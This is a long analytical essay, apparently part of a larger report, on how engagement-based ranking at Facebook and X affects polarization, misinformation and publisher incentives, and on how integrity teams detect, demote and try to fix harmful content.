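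This could also explain why chronological feeds had no effect on attitudes in the 2020 Facebook experiment, which only turned ranking off. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The results for turning ranking on also come from only about 1,200 people.

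Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people said they supported. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities.

A shift towards conservative opinions isn't in itself a harm to society, and people will judge it differently depending on their politics. But people of any party might object to a ranking rule that changes users' opinions about a war without their knowledge. It is also unclear whether the engagement weights caused the shift. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

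### The sceptics' case

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied to the company's critics in a statement that Hagey and Horwitz quote: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that, according to research, certain partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

Partisan hatred existed before Facebook, so Facebook didn't create it, but critics need only argue that Facebook made it worse.

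Sceptics have better evidence from experiments that changed people's feeds without measurably changing their attitudes. In another of the 2020 Facebook studies, researchers cut content from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. The newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months and also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

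The average user already saw little content from untrustworthy sources, which helps explain the result. Politics is also a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential election. But exposure was highly concentrated, so an average over all participants could hide an effect on the few people who saw a lot of this content.

Meta's involvement is another possible reason to doubt these results. The company funded the study of chronological feeds and supplied 12 of its authors, according to University College Dublin, although Meta says it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who evaluated the collaboration, said the research was rigorous but that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Meta's involvement probably doesn't explain the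 results, though, because Gauthier and colleagues worked without any help from X and also found no effect on attitudes when they turned ranking off.

The effects researchers do find are small. Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-degree change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility in the United States, but the comparison is generous, because hostility that builds up over three years lasts longer than a change produced during a study. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines the results of 77 attempts to reduce partisan hostility, which improved feelings by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. The improvement faded within two weeks.

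Piccardi and colleagues respond to doubts about whether their effect would last by pointing out that a ranking rule, unlike most of these treatments, affects people every time they open the app. This is a fair reply, but nobody knows whether the effect would grow over a year of daily use or shrink as people got used to the new feed.

### What a short experiment can miss

In all these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. Participants with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends who had ranked feeds, and some of those friends presumably shared things that ranking had shown them. Ranking can therefore affect both groups, which makes the difference between them smaller than the full effect of ranking.

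Publishers and politicians also write for the ranking rule that most of their audience has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ranking leads them to write angrier posts, which raises everyone's hostility by 10 points. Suppose also that putting the angriest posts at the top adds another 2 points. An experiment that turns ranking off for one user in 10,000 can measure only the 2 points, because publishers and politicians go on writing for the other 9,999. An accurate experiment could therefore find almost no effect even if ranking did serious harm.

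The effects these experiments miss could also favour ranking. If Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed, publishers would probably flood it with posts and make it worse than the one volunteers tried in 2020.

One way round the problem is to study a change that a platform made for everybody. Shaw (2025) examines a 2018 update to Facebook's algorithm, presumably the switch to MSI. After the update, people's networks became more like-minded and they engaged more with news that matched their views. Among mainstream outlets, engagement shifted from reliable to unreliable ones. This kind of study can capture how both publishers and readers respond. But Shaw relies on the timing of the update, so other changes in the news or at Facebook in 2018 could explain part of the result.

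Experiments in which people leave a platform also test a bigger change than a new feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. But people who leave lose their friends' posts and their groups as well as the ranking, so it is hard to know which of these made the difference.

### Exposure, feelings and lasting attitudes

Engagement ranking very likely exposes people to more incivility or outrage than a chronological feed does, since experiments on Facebook, Twitter and Bluesky found this. In the one large comparison of false content, however, the ranked feed showed less of it, though emergency measures account for an uncertain share of the difference.

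Hostile posts probably make people angrier and slightly colder towards the other party for a while. It is much less certain that engagement ranking as a whole has this effect, because neither the Facebook study nor the X study found any change in affective polarization when researchers swapped one feed for the other.

The evidence on lasting attitudes is too limited to support either side. The results from X suggest that ranking can influence opinions through the accounts people choose to follow, and that people keep following those accounts after returning to a chronological feed. But no experiment has tracked people for years, or changed the ranking for a whole country and compared it with another.

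## How publishers, parties and creators adapt to the metric

Backstrom's third premise is that someone will find and exploit the gaps in a ranking rule. Whether this is true depends on how people who post respond to ranking.

Publishers and the ranking system influence each other. A publisher sees which of its posts reach the most people and makes more like them, so the platform has more such posts to choose from. Suppose provocative posts outscore all others, a user sees 20 posts in a sitting, and five of the posts available that day are provocative. A quarter of the user's feed is then provocative. If publishers respond by producing 20 such posts a day, the whole feed becomes provocative, although neither the ranking formula nor the user's tastes have changed.

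The ranking models also learn from the changed supply of posts, because they predict comments from how people reacted to earlier ones. If some publishers find that asking readers to name the worst film ever made draws hundreds of replies, the models learn to predict many comments on similar posts. The next such post starts with a high score, and publishers who haven't tried the trick see their competitors overtake them.

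### Adapting, baiting and faking

Some of this adaptation is good for users. A bakery that notices its videos spread further than its photos may start filming its bakers at work, and its customers may well prefer that. In that case, the bakery can learn what people like from engagement, much as it does from sales figures.

Baiting means designing a post to provoke a reaction, whether or not it gives the reader anything of value. If the bakery writes that only an idiot butters fresh bread, real customers will comment, but their comments are poor evidence of whether they enjoy the bakery's page. Bait can be hard to distinguish from honest adaptation because the baker may sincerely have strong views about buttering bread.

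Menczer (2021), in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*, explains that faked engagement from fake accounts or automated software can mislead people as well as ranking systems. His laboratory built Fakey, a game that simulates a news feed. When players could see that many others had engaged with an article from an unreliable source, they were more likely to like or share it and less likely to flag it for fact-checking, so fake likes can attract real ones.

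Menczer's group also studied an algorithm that ranks items by a mixture of quality and popularity. Giving weight to popularity generally lowered the quality of what people saw. When few people have seen an item, its engagement depends largely on chance. If a poor item gets lucky early, the algorithm can rank it higher and keep it popular. Someone who fakes engagement may therefore need to do so only in a post's first hours.

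Fake accounts can also draw real engagement. Between June and October 2020, a group from Kosovo used six fake Facebook accounts and a compromised comedy page to post memes and links to websites that copied Fox News. Users with no connection to the group reshared these posts hundreds of thousands of times.

An integrity team can remove a fake account without judging what it posted. Bait from a genuine account is harder to deal with, because someone has to decide whether the post is provocative or just opinionated.

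### After Facebook's 2018 change

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz, his example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Since a significant comment earned thirty times the points of a like, the comments could have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care were not spreading well.

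Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said the new ranking also favoured junk science, extremely disturbing news and gross images.

Peretti had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on posts that went viral on Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local news site Topix 53%. Facebook had warned publishers that a feed centred on friends and family would probably hurt them, so these losses don't show that it was rewarding outrage. But Peretti's complaint is more credible because he was criticising a post that had done well for his own company.

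Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a late-2018 internal analysis of 14 publishers, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage", which found that the more negative comments a post provoked, the more likely people were to click its link. A publisher that earns advertising money from website visits could therefore profit from anger even if the ranking formula ignored comments. The analysis found only a correlation, though, and shocking news may attract both clicks and angry comments without any baiting.

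Political parties gave similar accounts to two Facebook researchers, who summarised them in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and said it had done so because of the new ranking. Hagey and Horwitz also report that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had dropped severely.

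According to the researchers, parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties claimed that they tried to avoid them, but that ultimately "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform, which would be a much more serious effect than a change of tone.

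All of this comes from what party staff told Facebook and from memos that journalists later chose to report. The Polish figure of 80% is one team's estimate, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame the algorithm. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher outside Facebook, said she had heard complaints from many parties in Central and Eastern Europe that the change made it harder to reach their supporters. Her account supports the general claim but not the 80% figure. A count of the party's posts before and after January 2018 would be much better evidence.

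Data from Spain is weak evidence of MSI's effect. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. But that period began before Facebook adopted MSI, and the dispute itself would have made people angrier.

Facebook's researchers put much of the blame on reshares, where misinformation and toxicity were especially common. They concluded that giving heavy weight to reshared material made angry voices more prominent. Reshares are especially valuable to publishers and parties because they can reach people who don't follow the page. In April 2019 a data scientist wrote that political operatives and publishers had told Facebook they relied more on negativity and sensationalism because recent changes favoured reshares.

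The emphasis on friends and family had benefits. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than those from distant acquaintances. This suggests that Facebook could have kept some of the gains of 2018 while giving publishers less reason to provoke people.

### Troll farms with the largest audiences

In 2019, Jeff Allen, who then worked at Facebook, wrote an internal study of troll farms, organisations that run many pages and spread provocative content. These troll farms operated from Eastern Europe, mainly Kosovo and Macedonia, and had little connection with their audience. MIT Technology Review obtained the study, and Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) summarises it.

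Together the farms' pages reached 140 million US users a month. The pages included all of the 15 largest aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the 15 largest aimed at Black Americans and four of the 12 largest aimed at Native Americans. Allen wrote that the operators, judging by how they produced content, had never interacted with an African American.

The farms' basic method, as Menczer explains, was to copy posts that had already received a lot of engagement and publish them as their own. This saved them the work of finding out what Americans would react to. Three-quarters of the users they reached didn't follow any of the farms' pages and saw the posts because Facebook's system recommended them.

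Allen (2022) later described the method publicly and in more detail in *The Integrity Institute's Analysis of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report*, as a combination of anonymous pages, unoriginal posts and networks of pages that publish nearly identical material. He points out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had targeted Americans in 2016, worked the same way. Its staff typically didn't know American culture well enough to write posts that would interest Americans, so they reused memes and articles that Americans had made.

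The figure of 140 million is easy to overinterpret, because monthly reach includes people who scrolled past a single meme, and a user who liked a copied prayer may have been happy with it. The operators' motives are also unclear. Allen saw signs that they had been in contact with the Internet Research Agency. *“Troll farms” and political ads*, a comment by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, suggests that "profiteering content spammers" would be a better name for them. Even if they only wanted money, they had built large audiences among groups that Russian propagandists had targeted before, and could have used those audiences for politics later.

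The study is still strong evidence for premise 3, because it draws on Facebook's own data rather than on what producers said about themselves. It also suggests how the ranking rule made the method profitable. According to Who Targets Me, Facebook gave far more weight to how much engagement a post got than to who had posted it. A Facebook spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the company was already investigating these topics when Allen wrote his report. Five of the farms were still active when the magazine published its article in September 2021.

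Copied material remained common among Facebook's most successful posts. In a 2022 analysis, Allen checked the 20 most-viewed posts and 20 most-viewed links in each of Facebook's quarterly reports. An item failed his check if nobody could identify who was responsible for it, if the account mainly reused other people's content, if a network of pages spread it in a spammy way, or if it broke Facebook's rules. The share that failed rose from 65% to 85% during 2021.

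Both producers and Facebook's own promotion choices contributed to that increase. Facebook had been boosting posts from health authorities such as UNICEF, but late in the year those posts were replaced on the lists by short Instagram videos that Facebook was now promoting. The lists also have only 20 items each and don't represent what an average user sees.

### Low-quality news outside Facebook

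If poor content gets more engagement only because of Facebook's formula, a different formula could fix the problem. But the largest study of this question, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and Rand, 2025), found a similar pattern on all seven of the other platforms it covered: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers collected 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, and scored each site by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

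They then compared posts by the same person. This matters because someone who links to unreliable sites may simply have more followers than someone who links to Reuters. A given user's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than their posts linking to the highest-quality sites.

The difference was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking can't fully explain it. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to engage with novel, negative or moralising content. If so, producers would have some reason to make such content even without engagement ranking, though a feed that rewards engagement strengthens the incentive.

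X was the only one of these platforms with data on views. Posts there with low-quality links also got more views, but that relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. Either X's ranking somewhat limited the reach of such posts, or the people who reshared them had few followers.

This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the troll-farm study. The 7% difference is small, and high-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it. The pattern also came more from weak engagement with well-known outlets such as the New York Times than from strong engagement with poor ones. The researchers rated whole sites rather than articles. They compared links that users chose to post, which doesn't show that a publisher would gain by lowering its standards. But a publisher that tests several headlines for every article would notice a 7% advantage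 that an ordinary user would miss.

### Why good posts contain bait too

Producers needn't choose between quality and bait, since a careful investigation can have a misleading headline. Immorlica and colleagues allow for this in their model of competing creators. Their main example uses simple formulas:

engagement = quality + bait

benefit to the user = baseline + quality − bait / tolerance

cost to the creator = quality + g × bait

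The baseline is the benefit a user gets from a post that took no effort. Each unit of bait lowers the creator's payoff by g, which is less than 1, and being recommended raises it by 1. The platform recommends the post with the most engagement, but a user won't read a post whose benefit is below zero.

That last condition ties quality to bait. If the baseline and the tolerance are both 1, users will read a post with no quality as long as it contains no more than one unit of bait. Each further unit of bait requires another unit of quality to keep them reading. The posts with the most bait are therefore also the posts with the most quality, and an integrity team that demoted them for their bait would be demoting the best work.

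Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from the Twitter audit, using the anger readers saw in a tweet as a measure of bait and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The two had a weak positive rank correlation, 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This isn't a convincing test, because likes are themselves a form of engagement and a tweet may get more of them because it is angry.

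Surprisingly, making bait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people read in the model. The table shows this for two competing creators, with a baseline and a tolerance of 1. The averages are for the post the platform recommends once neither creator can do better by changing strategy.

| Cost of a unit of bait (g) | Average quality | Average bait | Average benefit to the user |
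|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

Creators put all their effort into quality when bait takes no effort to produce, because higher quality lets them add more bait without losing the reader. If bait does take a lot of effort, producing it leaves them less for quality.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, because creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. If so, X's release of its weights could benefit its users. But the last column of the table gives reason to doubt this, since users do best when bait takes the most effort to make and they encounter less of it. Even then, their benefit is far below the 1 that random recommendations would give, as it is in every row.

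In the model, ranking on engagement can also harm the platform's own interests, because ranking on quality can produce more engagement if users differ enough in how much bait they tolerate. Creators who compete on engagement each aim at users with a particular level of tolerance, and such a small audience isn't worth much effort. In one case with ten types of user and bait that takes no effort to add, the average quality people read is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranks on quality. A platform could only approximate a ranking on quality, for example by surveying some users. If all users have the same tolerance, ranking on engagement gets at least as much engagement as ranking on quality.

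### How much bait a platform has to catch

Creators may also avoid bait if the platform is likely to catch it. Suppose that a unit of effort earns 1 when a creator spends it on quality and 3 when they spend it on bait, and that bait earns nothing if the platform catches it. If the platform catches a share d of all bait, the average return on bait is 3 × (1 − d). Quality pays at least as well when

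3 × (1 − d) ≤ 1, or d ≥ 2/3

So the platform has to catch at least two-thirds of bait. If it catches only half, bait still earns 1.5, and a creator who cares only about earnings will choose it.

The result depends on how quickly the platform acts. The Facebook data scientist who wrote about reshares in 2019 noted that harmful posts could go viral "often before we can catch it". If bait has already earned half its reward by the time it is caught, it earns 1.5 even when the platform catches every piece, so detection alone can never make quality more rewarding than bait. Penalties make detection more effective. If a creator who is caught also loses 3, for example because the platform limits the page's reach for a month, catching one-third of the bait is enough.

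The two-thirds threshold assumes that the creator is good at making quality content. Creators who are worst at it are the hardest to deter from making bait. For example, a troll farm in Kosovo that knows little about its American audience might earn only 0.3 from a unit of effort on quality, so it would prefer bait until the platform caught 90% of the bait.

### AI-generated posts and payments to creators

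Generative AI can greatly change these returns. A page owner who once searched for viral posts to copy can now ask a program for a hundred new pictures of the same kind. If AI lets a unit of effort produce ten times as much bait but no more quality, bait earns 30 and the platform has to catch about 97% of it. If AI also doubles the amount of quality that a unit of effort produces, the platform still has to catch about 93%.

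The threshold would stay at two-thirds if AI reduced the work equally for honest and dishonest creators. That seems unlikely for news, because a program can invent a touching picture of a lost dog in seconds, while someone still has to attend a council meeting and check what happened. Equal savings are more plausible in translation or animation, where AI may save an honest creator as much time as a dishonest one.

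In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, making bait easier to produce would raise quality. But the model assumes that each creator makes only one post and that users can tell before reading whether a post is worth their time. Neither assumption fits a page that publishes hundreds of generated images a day and needs only a few to succeed.

AI also makes unoriginal pages harder to recognise. In Allen's test, a post counts as unoriginal if someone can find an earlier copy. A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so it would pass that part of the test even if many other pages had published very similar images.

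Payments to creators add to the incentive. To make money, a page with a huge audience used to need something to sell or a website with advertisements, but some platforms now pay creators directly, based on how many people watch or respond. Suppose a platform pays an average of 20 cents for a post. A bait post that costs 50 cents to make loses money even if the platform never catches any bait. If AI reduces the cost to 5 cents, such posts make money unless the platform catches at least three-quarters of them before paying.

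## What integrity teams do and what limits them

A platform that keeps an exploitable metric needs people to limit the damage. Backstrom gave that job to Facebook's integrity team. Such a team is limited by how well it can recognise harmful posts and by what the company lets it do about them.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the work of integrity teams. All eight authors worked at Facebook. They use "integrity" to mean that posts and users' behaviour follow the platform's published rules. The teams also deal with posts that break no rule but serve users badly, such as clickbait.

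### From a suspicious pattern to a response

If posts claiming that salt water cures flu start to spread, the integrity team may learn of them from users' reports or from software that scans new posts. Comments are another clue. Halevy and colleagues note that a post with 15 disbelieving comments after 1,000 views is more likely than most to be a hoax.

Next, the team has to define what it is looking for. This is difficult because a nurse who writes that salt water does not cure flu uses nearly the same words as the hoax that it does. Facebook's hate speech rules present a similar difficulty, because they allow people to repeat an insult in order to criticise it.

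The team also needs to know how common the posts are. Facebook's main measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Facebook (2019) compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Counting views makes sense because one false cure that a million people see does more harm than a thousand unseen copies.

Staff estimate prevalence by sampling views and labelling the posts that were viewed. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Prevalence metric*. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views show a violation, the estimate is 0.2%, but the true figure could easily be 0.1% or 0.3%. Detecting small changes takes a much bigger sample.

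People can't check every post, so the team builds a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and estimates the chance that a new post breaks the rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Classifiers are harder to build for rare offences such as child trafficking because there are few examples to learn from.

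Besides deleting or demoting posts, an integrity team can add friction, for instance by making it harder to reshare a post or run certain searches. It can also propose a change to the ranking weights, which affects everyone's posts.

The team then tests its chosen response, usually in an A/B test that measures the effect on both prevalence and engagement, and asks for approval to launch. It has to keep monitoring after launch, because people selling the false cure might put their claim in an image, where text-only software would miss it, and the team would have to start again.

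### Why teams demote what they are unsure about

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 posts break a rule, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 posts. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, about 11 of every 12 deleted posts would be false positives, meaning they broke no rule.

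The team could set a stricter threshold, but the classifier might then catch only 50 of the 100 bad posts and wrongly flag ten others. One deletion in six would still be a mistake.

In 2020, Facebook deleted a post automatically only if the classifier was extremely confident. It sent less certain cases to reviewers and could demote those posts during the review. A calculation shows why demotion suits these cases. Suppose leaving up a bad post does 8 units of harm and deleting a good one does 10. Demotion takes away 80% of a post's views, so a demoted bad post does 1.6 units of harm, and wrongly demoting a good post does 2. The table gives the expected harm of each choice.

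| Chance that the post breaks the rule | Leave it | Demote it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, demotion is the best choice when the chance is between 24% and 83%. That range depends on the assumption that a wrongful demotion does little harm, which a shopkeeper who relies on Facebook for customers might dispute.

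Demotion also suits borderline posts, which come close to breaking a rule but don't break it. A platform that deleted them would enforce a stricter rule than the one it published, but it has no duty to put them at the top of anyone's feed. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says the company makes some borderline posts, such as gory images, less visible to people who prefer not to see them.

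But a demotion can fail if the ranking score is high enough. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's demotion could halve a score, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top of the feed. One employee wrote of the fear that "civic demotions" were not working.

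A weighted sum of probabilities can't reach a billion with weights like Facebook's. Some other part of the score, perhaps a multiplier or a predicted count of future reshares, must have produced these values. The integrity team's classifier could have classified every one of these posts correctly without changing the feed.

### Reshares and the downstream boost

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. If Juan reshares Saanvi's video and Wei, who doesn't know Saanvi, sees it, that is a deep reshare. This limit needs no classifier, so it works even on a hoax that nobody has noticed yet, but it would also limit an appeal to find a missing child.

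Facebook's data scientists later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). It raised a post in a user's feed if the models predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A rumour could therefore rank high for a user because strangers were likely to argue about it, even if the user wasn't.

Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz report that it was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

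According to Stepanov's April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg would extend the change only if there was no "material tradeoff with MSI impact". He might have accepted a small loss, but his condition meant that Facebook would judge a correction to the disputed metric by that same metric. Removing the downstream boost deliberately gives up some comments and shares, so a test that counted them was likely to make the fix look bad.

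### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

Facebook gave users five emoji reactions besides the like, including "love", "sad" and "angry". It soon gave all of them extra weight in its ranking formula, on the theory that a reaction showed stronger feeling than a like. Merrill and Oremus trace what happened to the weight on the "angry" reaction.

| Date | An angry reaction was worth |
|---|---|
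| 2017 | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 likes |

Staff saw the risk early. In an internal message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked whether the extra weight would fill the News Feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The formula could also count a reaction as a sign that a user wanted more of something when the user meant the opposite. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction for things they disliked, although this made Facebook show them more of those things.

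In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or toxic civic posts and on health misinformation. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or less. One employee called it an easy fix compared with trying to identify toxic comments. But Facebook rejected a worldwide launch at the last minute. Another employee wrote afterwards that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to value some emotions more than others.

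Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction in 2020, and that September it set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active as before.

That last result comes from a single document, and the change to the angry reaction's weight may not explain all of it, because Facebook changed other weights in the same period. "Love" and "sad" rose to two likes, and single-character comments, which had counted for as much as 15 likes, no longer counted. People had been using such comments to push posts up the feed.

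The result is still plausible, because angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from likes and reactions. They were concentrated on bad posts, so removing their points could do a lot of good with little downside. If so, Facebook gained very little by waiting after the 2019 proposal.

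### Trusted news after the 2020 election

Facebook also scored publishers on quality. This score, called "news ecosystem quality" or NEQ, normally played a minor part in ranking. Several days after the November 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give it more weight, according to a New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *After the U.S. Election, Facebook Adjusted Its News Feed to Show News*. CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan sites on the right and left, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

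Facebook reversed the change in December, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. A spokesman told the New York Times that the change had been a temporary measure to limit inaccurate claims about the election.

Other emergency measures ended at about the same time. Facebook had been demoting posts based on classifier predictions with fairly low confidence, which executives had at first hesitated to allow. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, the company stopped doing this in early December 2020 and resumed after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

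Bagchi and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy sources lost about a quarter of their share of news views in this period suggests that the measures worked, but it doesn't show that Facebook should have kept all of them. A weak classifier demotes many innocent posts, and more people may accept that for a few weeks after a disputed election than in an ordinary month. The argument for ending the NEQ boost is less obvious, since the boost didn't depend on guesses about individual posts. But it gave Facebook's own ratings of publishers more influence over what millions of people read.

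### Who has to approve a fix

Besides refusing fixes that reduced engagement, Facebook refused some for political reasons, according to an internal critique that a departing employee, Tom Cunningham, posted in December 2020. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, Cunningham (2020) writes that significant changes to ranking usually went through a review that included the Public Policy team, which also dealt with governments. He adds that this team often blocked changes that would hurt powerful political actors.

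For example, in July 2020 reviewers vetoed changes to the groups that Facebook recommended. They expected the changes to noticeably reduce traffic for some political producers and prompt accusations of bias during the election campaign. Cunningham also quotes a colleague who had seen the company withdraw working safeguards for similar reasons.

He wanted a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. A colleague pointed out that Twitter already kept the two functions in separate parts of the company. Another colleague feared that a firewall would get Facebook into trouble with governments and so endanger the good it did elsewhere.

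### Massachi's argument about growth

Sahar Massachi, a former Facebook integrity worker who co-founded the Integrity Institute, compares a heavily tuned platform to the top of a hill, because almost any change an integrity team makes will reduce growth.

Massachi argues that even after an integrity team wins approval for a fix, other teams have a strong incentive to undo it, though nobody intends to. Suppose the integrity team reduces the weight on comments, and comments fall by 0.5%. A month later, designers try a bigger comment box under news posts, see comments rise by 0.5% and launch it. They have brought back some of the quarrels without knowing that anyone had tried to reduce them.

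Cunningham expected the same thing to happen to the limits on downstream MSI. He believed that Facebook still counted downstream comments and shares when it judged experiments, even where the ranking formula no longer rewarded them. An engineer who found a feature that clickbait posts had in common could add it to the formula, bring the clickbait back and report a successful launch. Cunningham was sceptical of the limits themselves, so he wasn't just complaining because his project had lost.

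Massachi's argument still allows for some fixes that barely reduce growth, because the top of a hill is almost flat and the first steps away from it lose little height. Suppose that one step reduces growth by 1 unit, two steps by 4 and five steps by 25, while each step removes 5 units of harm. The first step then gives up 1 unit of growth to remove 5 units of harm, while the fifth gives up another 9 to remove the same amount. A company could therefore make several fixes with little loss of growth before it faced a hard choice, and removing the angry reaction was apparently one such fix.

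However, a platform with billions of users can measure even tiny losses in engagement, while the harm a fix prevents may not appear in the company's top metrics at all. A fix that barely reduces engagement can then look like a pure loss. Whether it launches depends on how large a loss executives consider "material".

### What can be said for Facebook

Facebook launched some fixes that it expected to lower engagement. It reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, although Zuckerberg worried about how a wider change would affect engagement, and the 2018 metric itself reduced time spent. These cases are consistent with Massachi's account, which allows for exceptions, but they count against the simpler claim that Facebook never gave up engagement for anything else.

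The leaked documents may also be misleading. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook integrity employee said that much of what the press called internal debate was people commenting on Facebook's internal network when they should have been working. Many of them had no part in the decisions, and readers can't tell which ones did because the copies given to reporters leave out names and job titles.

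This is a good reason to discount an anonymous remark about the angry reaction. It is a much weaker reason to discount Stepanov's memo, because she led the team and had just briefed Zuckerberg. Cunningham's account is somewhere between the two. He gives dated cases and quotes colleagues, but he apologises in case he has mischaracterised the debate about downstream MSI, which he hadn't followed closely.

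Another defence is that people can disagree with an integrity team's idea of quality. In the debate about the angry reaction, some employees argued that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

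Fact-checks can be just as contentious. A video by the group Live Action discussed whether abortion is medically necessary, and in 2019 a fact-checker rated it false. Republican senators complained, and Facebook exempted the video from fact-checking. According to Cunningham, the international body that certifies fact-checkers upheld the rating but said the fact-check should have disclosed its authors' links to advocacy groups.

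This is a reason to publish the standards an integrity team uses and to let people appeal. It doesn't justify leaving the formula alone, since counting a comment as much as thirty likes was also a judgement about quality.

### Patching cases or changing the objective

A platform can go on finding bad posts one by one, or it can change what its ranking rewards. Cunningham's post on downstream MSI helps to compare these remedies. In a slightly simplified form, he writes the ranking score as

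V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

Upstream engagement is what the platform expects from the person seeing the post, and downstream engagement is what it expects from others if that person passes it on. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁ for a post that a classifier flags, while limiting downstream MSI lowers γ₂ for a whole category of posts. The table shows how each change affects three invented posts when γ₁ and γ₂ both start at 1.

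| Post | Upstream | Downstream | Original score | After halving the rumour's score | After setting γ₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour | 8 | 42 | 50 | 25 | 8 |
| Flood warning | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Friend's photo | 24 | 2 | 26 | 26 | 24 |

Both remedies move the rumour from first place to last. But removing the downstream term also cuts the flood warning's score by three-quarters, while the warning ranks first after the demotion. Cunningham similarly argued that, for a given level of engagement, limiting the downstream term leaves more bad content in the feed than demoting bad posts directly.

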